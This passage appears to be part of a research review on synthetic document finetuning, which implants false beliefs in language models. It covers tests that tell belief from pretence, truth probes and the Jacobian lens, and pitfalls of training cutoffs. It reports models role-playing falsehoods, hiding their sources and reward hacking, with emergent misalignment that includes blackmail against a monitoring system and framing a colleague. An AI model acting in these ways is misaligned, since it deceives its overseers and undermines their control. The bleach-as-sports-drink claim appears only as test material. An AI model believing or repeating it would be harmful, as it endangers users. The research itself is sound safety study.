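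When the researchers also pointed out other facts about the world that contradict an implanted belief, the SDF models usually kept the belief and claimed that the two were compatible, often with vague remarks about the need for nuance. Detailed contrary evidence was much more effective, especially when it appeared to come from a web search. But fabricated search results that supported the false claim swayed the untouched model about as much. Abandoning an implanted fact after seeing a search result is therefore poor evidence that a model never believed it, because models also abandon facts they learned in ordinary training.

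### Does more reasoning help?

A model that is playing along might stop if it had more time to think. *Believe It or Not* tested this with SDF versions of Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, using six facts, two from each class except events after the cutoff.

The researchers varied the amount of reasoning in four ways. They asked for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps of thought, gave increasingly demanding instructions to analyse the question, told the model to think for anything from five seconds to a working day, and forced it to use an exact number of tokens. They also told it to consider how reliable its knowledge was and whether that knowledge contradicted other known facts.

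None of this consistently reduced belief in the implanted facts. In the cake example, Qwen acknowledged that 350°F is common advice but still chose 450°F. Models reversed an initial position in at most 10% of reasoning traces. When they did, they tended to move towards the truth if the implanted fact was egregious and towards the falsehood if it was more plausible.

The experiment stopped at 1,200 tokens because the model only repeated itself after that. The model may believe the facts, or, as the researchers note, its training may never have taught it to use reasoning to question what it takes to be true. The test also lacks a comparison with a model known to be pretending, which might reason for just as long and stay in its role.

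### The pretending model

The strongest objection to the original tests comes from an independent replication. A researcher trained Llama 3.3 70B for three passes over 10,000 documents claiming that honey spoils quickly because of its high sugar content, when the sugar actually helps preserve it. The trained model scored between 0.48 and 0.78 on the four tests, not far from Wang and colleagues' results for egregious facts. Before this training, the model scored close to zero on almost everything.

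The researcher then tried to match these scores with prompts alone. Stating the honey claim in the system prompt worked badly on every test except MCQ Knowledge. The researcher then added ten examples, each showing an assistant answering in line with a false system prompt. Examples based on common misconceptions, such as glass being a slow-flowing liquid, helped mainly on open-ended questions. When the examples used blatant falsehoods, such as the Pacific being smaller than Lake Superior, the prompted model beat the fine-tuned one on all four tests.

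The blatant examples seemed to work as an instruction to pretend, so the researcher wrote a system prompt that directly told the model to pretend the false fact was true and to answer all questions accordingly. The model scored 100% on all four tests. It still scored 100% or nearly so when the researcher added either of two checks from Wang and colleagues, the warning about false training or a description of the truth. A model told to pretend can thus outscore one whose beliefs researchers have tried to change.

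The same researcher gives a reasonable defence of the tests. A pregnancy test is still good even though adding hormones to the sample can cause a false positive. Models generally answer a straight question with what they believe, so the tests should work if nobody tells the model to pretend. The researcher accepts this defence for measuring what ordinary models believe.

But the defence is weaker when researchers use the tests to develop ways of implanting beliefs, because they may unintentionally tell the model to pretend. The blatant examples did this without using the word "pretend". Selecting methods by their test scores increases the risk. *Believe It or Not*, for example, chose the best of 20 system prompts by their scores on Generative Distinguish, which it calls Context Comparison. If one of the 20 had made the model role-play, this procedure would probably have favoured it.

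A model trained on synthetic documents might recognise their purpose and play along, even though the documents contain no instruction to pretend. Two results in *Believe It or Not* count against this. Training a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a post about SDF before implanting the facts did not weaken the beliefs, and neither did pasting the post into the system prompt afterwards. Before it was trained on the documents, the Llama model rated many of them as clearly machine-written when asked, but the training still changed its answers.

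### Using harm as a test

The researcher who ran the replication proposed looking for cases where pretending conflicts with another of the model's goals. Developers train most models to avoid harming users, so a model that only pretends to believe a dangerous false claim should stop pretending when a user is about to act on it, while a model that sincerely believed the claim would see no danger and have no such reason to change its answer.

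To test this, the researcher implanted the claim that bleach is a good sports drink because its sodium hypochlorite replaces electrolytes lost in sweat. The test questions came from users who clearly planned to drink it undiluted, because Llama would play along if the bleach was diluted or the user's plan was unclear.

The researcher expected the fine-tuned model to score high and the others low, but no condition exceeded about 20%, and the model told to pretend scored highest. The test might have been impossible to pass, but the researcher doubted this because Llama readily recommends real sports drinks. SDF might not produce real belief, or the training might have been too light for such an implausible claim. The researcher thought light training was the most likely explanation because Wang and colleagues had got their best Llama results from four passes over 40,000 documents.

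Someone with experience of such experiments suggested that the documents were the problem. The bleach model also scored very low on Open-Ended Belief and Generative Distinguish, so it had hardly learned the claim. Qwen wrote the documents and may not have fully complied, so some may never have stated the claim clearly and others may have contradicted it. If so, the low harm score is no evidence against the test or SDF.

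The reply suggested filtering the documents, or implanting a claim that is harmless alone and dangerous only in combination with something else. A model might learn that uranium is lighter than air and then be asked about jumping off a building on a uranium surfboard. Such a claim should be easier to teach, and the model would have to draw the dangerous conclusion itself.

*Believe It or Not* reports a more successful harm test. In scenarios where the false answer would cause harm, the SDF models stuck to implanted facts that were subtle or about events before the cutoff much more often than a model told to pretend, although the pretending model scored high on other tests. This is the best behavioural evidence so far that SDF can do more than induce role-play, at least for facts that are not absurd.

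A model's reluctance to do harm is also an imperfect test of belief, because it may weaken in a fictional scenario. The researcher who designed the bleach test found that DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, gave harmful answers in an elaborate scenario even when a tag marked it as fictional. A model that pretends thoroughly enough might therefore appear to believe an implanted fact.

### Which tests would catch a pretender?

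Passing a test is evidence of belief only if a pretending model would be less likely to pass than a believing one. Suppose a researcher thinks training is equally likely to have produced belief or pretence. If believers pass a test 90% of the time and pretenders always pass, a pass lowers the chance of belief from 50% to 47%. If 80% of believers and 20% of pretenders pass, a pass raises it to 80%.

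| Test | How a pretending or prompted model does | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The four original tests | The pretend prompt scores 100% in the replication | They can't rule out role-play |
| Tasks, implications, estimates and other languages | A convincing prompt mostly passes | They can't rule out role-play |
| Warning that training taught a falsehood | Results for the pretend prompt conflict | The outcome may depend on wording |
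| Finding errors, and debate | A convincing prompt often gives way | A firmer instruction to stay in role might hold |
| Longer reasoning | The Qwen3-32B experiment covers only SDF | A pretender might also persist |
| Harmful consequences | The pretend prompt does much worse than SDF on subtle facts and past events | Egregious facts, and models that ignore harm in fiction |

In *Believe It or Not*, a model prompted to pretend did well on direct questions but poorly once the researchers also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. In the replication, its score stayed close to 100% even with that warning. The replication used only one fact, and a model given contradictory instructions may follow either of them depending on how they are worded. A researcher who relies on this check should therefore also run it on a pretending model, with the same fact and wording.

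Every model in the table that pretends does so because of a prompt, which another prompt can override. A model trained to pretend might keep pretending regardless of the prompt. *Believe It or Not* therefore trained a model to pretend, using conversations whose system prompt labelled the facts as false and instructed the model to treat them as true. Without that prompt, the model no longer gave the false answers. The researchers suggest that this kind of training changes how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers.

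If so, the beliefs that SDF implants are probably not pretence of this kind, since they persist when no prompt asks for them. But when the researchers put similar instructions at the top of documents instead of conversations, the instructions fully prevented implanting only for egregious facts. The experiment also doesn't cover a model that has learned to pretend without a cue.

*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* tests whether Qwen acts on its own knowledge or imitates the character that its training describes. The researchers trained it on about 20,000 documents saying that Qwen3 holds a certain belief and that the belief is false. One such belief was that lipoic acid plays no part in a particular enzyme's work. The model then tended to act on the false belief when the system prompt said that it was Qwen, and less when the prompt called it Claude or gave it no name. An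 instruction to role-play as Qwen had the strongest effect.

Here, the documents gave the truth, so the model was acting on something it had reason to know was false, and sometimes its own name in the prompt was enough to trigger this. It acted on dangerous false claims much less, such as the claim that a toxic nickel compound forms only in industrial heat. The dangerous claims may have been less plausible, but the study considers this explanation unlikely. The pattern had exceptions, since one harmless claim about haemoglobin hardly took hold, and the myth that the Great Wall is visible from space appeared under the Claude prompt too.

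Changing the name in the system prompt would also be an easy check on ordinary implanted facts. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should give that temperature under any name, unless the prompt asks it to play a character with other views. If the answer changes with the name, the label should include the conditions under which the model gives it. The same applies to the model that uses an inverse cube law in its calculations but rejects it on request. A single label of "believes" or "doesn't believe" would be wrong for some of its answers, and an elicitation method's score could depend just on how the question was asked.

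## What do internal states and later training reveal about an implanted belief?

A model's answers about an implanted fact can change with the wording of the question or the name in the prompt, so researchers have also looked for other evidence. Some read the model's activations while it processes the claim. Others train the model further and check whether it changes as a model that held the belief would.

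### Standard truth probes

A truth probe learns to separate true from false statements about ordinary facts, and the experimenter then applies it to the implanted one. *Believe It or Not* trained such probes on Llama 3.3 70B's layer 35 activations, using 200 true and false answers to questions from DBpedia, and checked that they also worked on other sets of simple statements. It then turned each question about an implanted fact into two statements, such as one giving the implanted baking temperature for cakes, 450°F, and one giving the original, 350°F. It credited the model with the implanted belief only if the probe classified the implanted statement as true and the original one as false. A probe that labelled statements at random would pass this test a quarter of the time, and one that labelled everything true would never pass.

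Most facts implanted by SDF passed the probe test, apart from the most egregious. Most facts stated only in the system prompt also passed, including kinds that the prompted model often gave up when someone argued with it. The probe may be detecting whether a statement fits all the information available to the model, including the prompt. Whatever the reason, experimenters can't use this kind of probe to tell stored knowledge from a claim the model has just read.

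### A stricter probe

The standard probe tests whether an implanted falsehood looks more like a truth than like other falsehoods. The researchers also tested whether anything in the activations distinguishes implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B, and also tested 20 facts they had not implanted. For each of the 60 facts, they trained a probe at layer 15 on the other 59, with the correct labels, and tested it on the one left out. A probe can succeed only by finding a pattern that implanted falsehoods share.

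These probes detected most of the false facts, including many that SDF had implanted. They missed all of the SDF facts about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events before it. The researchers conclude that no linear probe can distinguish the missed facts from genuine knowledge. That conclusion is a little too strong, because a fact could have its own signature that a probe trained on other facts would not learn. The result for events after the cutoff is also less impressive than it sounds, because the model often preferred the false version of those events even without SDF training.

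### Why a detectable fact may still be a belief

A model may represent an implanted fact differently because of where it came from and still believe it, just as a person may remember learning one fact from a textbook and another from a podcast and believe both. The synthetic documents use different words from ordinary web pages, and the model was trained on them last.

This is why the researchers also implanted true facts. A probe that learned to label whatever the synthetic documents claimed as false would be right about all 20 implanted falsehoods but wrong about all 20 implanted truths. When the researchers left the implanted truths out of the probe's training, it classified more of the before-cutoff facts as false, but it still mostly classified two of the five, and all the after-cutoff facts, as true. So some of what a probe can detect is a fact's origin.

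To see what the original probe relied on, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features that people can try to interpret. Some of the most heavily weighted features concerned falsehood, such as one that responds to conspiracy theories. But others responded to how normal a text sounds, and the probe rated normal-sounding text as more likely to be true. Since SDF documents use so many words that express surprise, the probe may have detected implanted facts partly by their style.

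Another group of features responded to hypothetical scenarios, and their activity pushed the probe towards classifying a statement as false. If the model represents an implanted fact the way it represents something introduced by "suppose that", it may be closer to playing along than to believing. This is weak evidence at most, because the researchers inspected only the top 20 features of one probe by hand. They also warn that a very capable model that knew about SDF could use traces of synthetic data as a reason to doubt the fact.

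### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Such traces are easy to find when all the training documents concern one subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of which had learned false facts through SDF. They ran each model and its version from before fine-tuning on 10,000 random web texts, and averaged the difference between their activations over the first five tokens. This difference revealed the subject of the training even though the texts were unrelated to it.

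They decoded the difference in two ways. The first converts it into a list of words. Depending on the model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training. The second, steering, adds the difference to the model's activations while it writes. When they steered a model trained on the cake documents and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it produced text about a cake-baking method.

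They then gave this information to an AI agent, along with five chances to send a prompt to both models. The agent identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without the information did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Details were harder to recover. For a false fact, naming the subject earned only two points out of five, and the agent with the information scored four or more for 30% of the models.

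The probable cause is overfitting. If every document is about cakes, the model can predict them better by always making cake-related words more likely. Consistent with this, removing the difference from the activations made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting the training documents, but made two of the three models better at predicting ordinary web text.

A method may find the subject of a model's training without recovering what the model knows about it. For example, a researcher who knows only that the training was about cakes can guess that it involved a false claim about cakes. A method that compares the model with its original version has an advantage on narrow training that it would lose on knowledge from ordinary training, since Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after broad chat training. They also found that the traces of narrow training remained readable when they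 compared the fine-tuned model with a version from before its chat training.

Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data weakens the traces. Adding one page for every ten synthetic documents weakened them considerably. With equal numbers, which *Believe It or Not* uses in its standard recipe, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the subject. However, the fact may not take hold as well. In the smallest Llama model, one page for every ten documents removed the traces but also weakened the implanted belief.

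Researchers who need a belief to influence behavior may therefore leave out the web pages. In the early experiments of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), models stated the implanted belief when asked but often did not use it in tasks. The researchers trained without the web pages or the masked tag. They searched all the models' responses and found no clear case of a model doubting its belief, but this search couldn't detect traces that appear only in the activations.

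### The Jacobian lens

A probe needs labelled examples and gives one score. A newer tool, the Jacobian lens, turns a model's activations into a list of words that it is inclined to say, now or later. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For a given layer, they measure how a tiny change in the activation *h* at one position would change the final layer's activation at that position and every later one. They average this effect over many positions and 1,000 prompts, which gives a matrix *J* for the layer. The lens then computes

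word scores = softmax(*W* · norm(*J* · *h*))

where *W* is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final activation into word scores, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Averaging over many prompts matters because it picks out what an activation generally disposes the model to say, not the use it happens to have in one sentence.

In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude has to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6, so the model was using the "spider" pattern. When Claude plays a character other than itself, the lens shows "fictional" and "disclaimer" at the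 start of its turns. Similar words might reveal that a model is only playing along with an implanted fact.

### A model trained to accept any fact in a tag

Sutradhar and Roger used the lens on the Qwen3-8B model that they had trained, with a method they call prompt-conditioned SDF, to accept any fact in a tag. Their belief rate counts only responses that act on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt, even in the reasoning. On new facts, the rate rose from 0.09 to 0.86, and training on documents about 100 facts was enough to reach 0.65. Part of that success depends on the test facts resembling the training facts, since the same language model wrote both. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate was about 0.16 after training on 100 facts and 0.6 after 4,000, compared with 0.54 and 0.76 on Sutradhar and Roger's own facts.

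The researchers then used reinforcement learning to stop the model from citing the tag. The model received a reward of 1 if it acted on the fact without naming its source and 0 otherwise, which is almost exactly what the belief rate measures. The belief rate rose, and on some tests it matched that of models trained by ordinary SDF on a single fact. But Sutradhar and Roger warn that the model could have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the fact any more than before, so the belief rate is harder to trust after such training.

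Their failed attempts show that this danger is real. In one, the model learned to write almost no reasoning, which is where it might have cited the tag, and its belief rate reached 1.0. After prompt-conditioned SDF on 1,000 or more facts, a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about 90% of the new facts, but the rate fell to 20% or less once responses that cited the prompt no longer counted.

The lens provides a measure that the researchers had not trained against. They counted how many of the top ten words in each readout were on a list of 50 English and Chinese words for falsehood or error, such as "wrong" and "mistaken". The table gives the average count over layers 16 to 28 when the model has just finished reading the tag. A value of 0.5 means an average of one such word in every two readouts.

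| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | False | 0.534 |
| Original Qwen3-8B | True | 0.007 |
| Ordinary SDF on one fact | The false fact it was trained on | 0.006 |
| Ordinary SDF on one fact | False facts used to train other SDF models | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False | 0.013 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |

The two rows for ordinary SDF are the most informative. These models still flag other false facts but not the ones implanted in them, as expected if they believe the implanted ones. They also seem somewhat more credulous in general. Their reading for other false facts is about 40% below the original model's, and when asked whether invented things such as the "Ondari River" are real or fictional, they gave "real" an average probability of 0.343, compared with 0.008 for the original. A small part of the apparent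 belief in the implanted fact may therefore come from a weaker tendency to doubt anything.

The near-zero reading for prompt-conditioned SDF is harder to interpret. Fitting a new lens to each trained model gave the same results, so fine-tuning did not simply break the lens. But the training lowered the readings for false statements in general. Untagged false statements in the system prompt gave a reading of 1.74 in the original model and only 0.31 to 0.34 in the trained ones. Training on thousands of documents that agree with the tag may have taught the model to stop checking statements in the system prompt, rather than to believe them.

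The readings also fail to predict which facts the prompt-conditioned model will defend. When the user told it twice that it was wrong, it held on to the fact 47% of the time, and its falsity reading for a fact had almost no correlation with how often it did so (+0.03). After reinforcement learning, the model held on 55% of the time and the correlation was −0.37, meaning it tended to defend a fact less often when the falsity reading was higher.

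A low reading can't rule out role-play, either. The list has words meaning things like "false", "confused" and "myth", but not "fictional" or "pretend", which one would expect from a model that is playing along. Anthropic also reports that Claude recalls simple facts without using the patterns that the lens reads, so a model could repeat an implanted claim by rote and the lens would show no doubt. A useful check would be to run the same test, with a longer list of words, on a model told to pretend.

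### Later training as a test of belief

If a model believes something, the belief should affect what it learns next. Jose and Stastny used this idea to test whether training Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic documents had implanted the belief that reward hacking is acceptable. Models that learn to reward hack often begin to misbehave in unrelated situations as well, an effect called emergent misalignment. Telling the model in its training prompts that hacking is fine largely prevents this misalignment. If the documents had convinced the model that hacking is fine, they should have had the same effect.

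Before the further training, the model took eleven tests of the belief, most adapted from *Believe It or Not*. Some asked for its opinion directly, and others gave it related tasks, argued with it, or asked it to judge examples of its own cheating. It showed the belief more often than the original model did on every test.

The researchers then trained the model by reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that a correct solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs into its code, and it soon did so nearly every time. Their misalignment score averages ten numbers. Eight are ratings of the model's behavior in 101 scenarios run by an automated auditor, and the other two are how often it uses blackmail to block a monitoring system and how often it frames a colleague for a violation.

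The four runs that started from the model with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five that started from the original model scored between 0.25 and 0.36. A permutation test, which checks how often a random split of the runs would produce a difference at least this large, gave *p* = 0.008. This is the lowest value the test could give (1/126), because there are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five.

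These figures overstate the effect of the later training, because the documents alone had raised the blackmail rate from about 0 to about 0.9. The blackmail test is one of ten components in the average score, so the documents added roughly 0.09 to that average before any reinforcement learning. Jose and Stastny therefore also report scores without the blackmail test.

| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to reward hack | Increase |
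|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| With the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

Misalignment rose four times as much in the model that had read the documents as in the one that had not. When the researchers trained the first model on problems without the loopholes, its misalignment reached only 0.334, so learning to cheat accounts for most of the increase.

The documents had not broken the model's existing link between reward hacking and misalignment, but SDF did create a new link. About 19,000 other documents stated that AI systems that reward hack tend to be consequentialists, who judge actions only by their outcomes. Neither these documents nor the training in reward hacking made the model much more consequentialist on its own, but the combination did.

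### A shallow belief or the wrong test?

Jose and Stastny conclude that the implanted belief may be shallow: the documents changed what the model said about reward hacking but not its underlying associations. The documents total 200 million tokens, a tiny amount compared with the hundreds of billions or more in a model's original training. They suggest that the documents may even have strengthened the association between reward hacking and misalignment that they were supposed to break. This is plausible, since a document arguing that reward hacking is not a sign of misalignment has to mention the two together.

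However, the test may have measured something other than belief. A person can believe that flying is safe and still panic on a plane. Reinforcement learning might similarly act on a model's associations regardless of what the model believes. The prompts that prevent misalignment also do more than state a belief. One asks the model to reward hack at every opportunity, so a model that cheats is following instructions. The documents give no such instruction, so they could fail to prevent misalignment even if the model believed them.

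The documents and the training may also not have been about the same behavior. The published example document praises AI systems that find loopholes and tell their developers about them, and one test question describes a system that sends its developers a detailed report. But the coding problems rewarded the model for exploiting loopholes without requiring it to report them. A model could accept everything in that document and still regard what it was learning to do as cheating. However, the model given the documents rated its own cheating more favorably than the original model did. Some other test questions are about invented institutions, such as an industry standard for finding loopholes, and a model could answer those by learning the fictional history without changing its view of reward hacking.

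The experiment would be better evidence about belief if researchers ran the same test on something the model had learned in ordinary training and clearly believed. If later training overrode that too, the test would be measuring the strength of old associations. The study is good evidence that passing the behavioral tests doesn't predict how a model will respond to further training. It is much weaker evidence that SDF beliefs in general are shallow, because it covers one model and one kind of further training, and the belief is partly a value judgement, whereas *Believe It or Not* tested factual claims. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* makes the related point that whether a belief holds across contexts probably depends mostly on its content and not on how the model acquired it.

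The result matters most for elicitation methods that train the model, because that training may damage the implanted belief. The experimenter should therefore repeat the belief tests after the method's training, and give a copy of the implanted model the same amount of training on unrelated material. If that copy of the cake model also goes back to 350°F, the experimenter can't attribute the answer to the method.

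## Do events after the training cutoff give reliable examples of what a model does not know?

An implanted fact gives the experimenter a question that the model should be able to answer. An elicitation experiment also needs known unknowns, which are questions whose answers the model cannot have learned. Suppose a probe reports hidden knowledge on 30 of 100 questions that a model answers wrongly. If it also reports hidden knowledge on 25 of 100 known unknowns, the first result is only weak evidence of hidden knowledge. Known unknowns also provide the guessing rate for the recovery formula, and they show whether a method that discourages "I don't know" brings out knowledge or makes the model invent answers.

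News from after a model's knowledge cutoff is an obvious source of facts it does not know. The experimenter writes questions about this news in the style of the main test and applies the elicitation method to both sets. For example, a model trained on text from before Disney announced Bob Iger's return as chief executive could only guess the date of the announcement. The design works only if the model has seen nothing about the event and can't infer the answer.

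### Cutoff dates and release dates

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) points out that developers state a cutoff to tell users when to distrust a model, not to guarantee that it was trained on nothing later. The date may cover only the main training run, while the fine-tuning data contain newer material.

Paleka and colleagues asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when Biden met Xi in 2023. It said there was no public record of a meeting, which fits its stated cutoff of October 2023. When they added a system prompt that gave the cutoff as November 2023, the model answered that the two had met in San Francisco on 15 November. The meeting wasn't officially announced until 8 November, but newspapers had discussed a possible visit in October. The model may therefore have guessed the date, and the researchers say they can't confirm a leak. Either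 way, the question would be a poor example of something the model is known not to know.

One can also estimate the cutoff from a model's answers. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and used an algorithm to find when the scores dropped.

| Model | Developer's cutoff | Cutoff the model gives when asked | Dates at which scores drop |
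|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| GPT-4o-mini | October 2023 | October 2021 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

The models' own statements are the worst guide, with errors of up to almost three years. The drops in the last column are more informative, but they don't give a safe starting date for known unknowns either. The average score of gpt-oss-120b fell from 0.72 to 0.19 on a scale of 0 to 2, so it may still know some events from the ten months between that drop and the developer's date. Refusals can also cause part of a drop. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions about events after December 2024, and a model may decline such questions even when its training data covered them. Elicitation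 methods exist partly to get past refusals, so researchers can't count a refused question as one the model doesn't know.

A model's knowledge often thins out well before its stated cutoff. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) traced the reasons in open training data. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on them, which is lower the better the model predicts a text. They call the month with the lowest perplexity the effective cutoff. For the RedPajama models it fell in 2019, although the training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. Over 80% of the Wikipedia text in those data came from earlier versions, because web crawls contain many old pages and the software that removes duplicates misses near copies.

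A model's effective cutoff therefore shows which version of a text dominates, not the most recent text it was trained on. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) applied the same method to five more models. It also reports that OLMo 2 models' answers to questions about 18 regularly changing facts didn't point to a single year.

A model can also know about a recent event and still answer from older training text. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested models on Vietnam's 2025 reform of its administrative units. Most models that knew about the reform still gave the pre-reform answer to a plain question. An experimenter who checks for ignorance with one such question could easily mistake events the model knows for events it doesn't.

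The model's release date is a much safer bound than its training cutoff, because the weights can't contain news from after their release. The bound is certain for open models, since anyone can keep the original files. Paleka and colleagues think it also holds for most commercially hosted models, because providers rarely change the weights of a named version, but Pęzik and colleagues are less confident about those models. If the experimenter trains the model further, the bound moves to the date of that training, since documents written by a newer model can contain newer facts.

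Using only events after a model's release limits the supply of questions. Meta released Llama 3.3 70B on 6 December 2024, so experimenters testing it in December 2026 can draw on two years of news, but they would have only a few weeks of news for a model released last month. Paleka and colleagues suggest instead leaving a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff, but this helps less as developers shorten the time between cutoff and release. Experimenters who must rely on a cutoff can follow *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026), which treats the cutoff date as uncertain and checks how much the results depend on it.

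### Newer information in the prompt

A model's weights can't contain facts from after its release, but its prompt can. Paleka and colleagues cite a reported system prompt for Anthropic's Claude app that mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's training cutoff was November 2024. An experimenter using the app could mistake such a fact for knowledge stored in the weights.

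A model may know the current date even though it falls after the training cutoff. *Dating the Model* (2026) found that a Qwen3 model called through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, knew the date even with an empty system prompt and no search tool. The provider had added the date where the researcher couldn't see it. The standard prompt format for Llama models includes today's date directly below a line that gives December 2023 as the cutoff.

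According to *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026), some dates in the prompt lowered Llama models' scores on standard benchmarks by at least ten percentage points. In those cases, the models refused the task or questioned the date in 11–52% of their replies. Such a refusal looks like ignorance but only reflects the prompt. Experimenters should set the date themselves where they can, and use the same one for known and unknown questions.

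Search tools are a bigger risk because they can reveal later information even when limited by date. Paleka and colleagues restricted a web search to January–September 2024 and got a page, supposedly from 14 January, that mentioned Nihon Hidankyo's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. Search engines also rank old pages by their later importance. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 returned prominent results about the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic.

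Filtering search results reduces leaks of post-cutoff facts but doesn't eliminate them. *OracleProto* (2026) checked 10,000 search results that had passed its filter and found that 137 stated facts from after the cutoff. At that rate, if leaks are independent, a model that reads 20 results per question has about a 24% chance of seeing at least one such fact, though that fact may not answer the question. An experiment about stored knowledge should turn search off.

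### Events that a model can guess

A model can correctly answer a question about an event after its training cutoff without having seen the answer. Pęzik and colleagues give the example of asking whether Aryna Sabalenka or Jessica Pegula won their 2025 US Open semi-final, which a model can get right half the time by guessing. Their software proposed about 8,400 questions, and they kept a fifth. Many of the rejected questions concerned scheduled events or earlier results, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021.

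Open questions reduce lucky guesses but don't eliminate them. PLLuM, a version of Mistral Small 3.2 with further training, got full marks on 20 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff (7.9%), through guesses or grading errors. The original Mistral model refused nearly all questions about 2025 and got all 15 of its attempts wrong. How often a model guesses right therefore depends partly on how willing it is to answer, which an elicitation method may change.

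Selecting surprising events creates the opposite problem, because a model that has not learned about them may choose the true version less than half the time, as with the after-cutoff facts in *Believe It or Not*. Such a score would show only that the events were unexpected, not that the model was avoiding answers it knew.

The remedy is to measure the guessing rate instead of assuming it. Suppose an experimenter writes two-option questions that pair real news with its opposite, and uses 200 events from after the release date as the known unknowns. On these, the original model picks the true version 30% of the time, and 42% with the elicitation method. On the main test, which covers older events, the method reaches 66%, and other evidence suggests that the model knows 60% of the answers.

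| Guessing rate used in the formula | Value | Share of known answers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Chance for two options | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Original model on the known unknowns | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Same model with the method in use | 0.42 | 0.82 |

The last row is correct because the method itself made the model pick the true version more often, even where it had nothing to recover. With 200 questions, the 95% margin of error on 0.42 is about seven percentage points, which puts the recovered share between 0.77 and 0.87. The correction also assumes that the older events are as surprising as the newer ones, so the experimenter must select both sets the same way.

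Sometimes the presence of a question in a test reveals the answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. Anyone who sees the question in a test graded in 2025 can infer that the answer is no, because a yes could not have been confirmed until 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset had settled early in this way.

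Questions written from news reports have a similar flaw, because their details can give away the answer. One dataset asks whether somebody will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would ask unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of that dataset is this specific, though they admit the judgement is subjective. Even weak classifiers exceeded 80% accuracy on its yes-or-no questions. Before using such questions, an experimenter can test them on a model released before the events to see how often guessing alone gives the right answer.

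### Telling a model to forget

Events from after the release date are scarce, so some researchers use older events and instruct the model to ignore what it learned after a chosen date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with nine models and about 470 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. Of these, 201 had settled before the earliest of the models' stated cutoffs and the rest after the latest. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023 and scored their probabilities with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

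If the instruction worked, the models would do equally well on both sets. It closed only 48% of the gap between them. It closed 91% on business questions but 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the training data contains far more text about elections and wars.

The later questions could just have been harder, but human forecasters on the site scored almost the same on both sets, 0.232 on the older and 0.243 on the newer. Questions that settled in the last quarter of 2024 provide another check, because they fall after GPT-5.1's stated cutoff but before DeepSeek-V3.2's. DeepSeek did better on them, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204, although it did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on questions that neither could have seen.

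When models answered directly, the gap was larger for reasoning models (0.086) than for the others (0.064). When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, 98.8% of the reasoning models' texts mentioned nothing from after the chosen date, so reading them would not have exposed the problem.

The study's own examples show how hard it is to find questions about events a model does not know. One of the supposedly unknown events is a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon by 1 January 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a stated cutoff of January 2025, and it cited a report from 25 November 2024 when reasoning about the ceasefire, so that question is a borderline case at best. Leaks like this improve scores on the newer set, so they would make the measured gap too small.

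Instructions to forget work better when the question asks directly about the forgotten fact. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) counted an instruction as successful if the model's answer changed to the one that fit the earlier date. This happened for about 82.5% of direct factual questions and 70% of questions about words whose meaning had changed, but only 19.2% of questions where the forgotten event was a cause of the answer. For example, a model told that its knowledge ends in 2018 should say the Tokyo Olympics will be held in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them came later. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3 succeeded on 48–72% of these causal questions.

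This result does not necessarily conflict with Li and colleagues' finding about reasoning models, because the two studies measure different things. A model can switch to the expected answer when the date implies one, and its knowledge can still affect the probabilities it gives.

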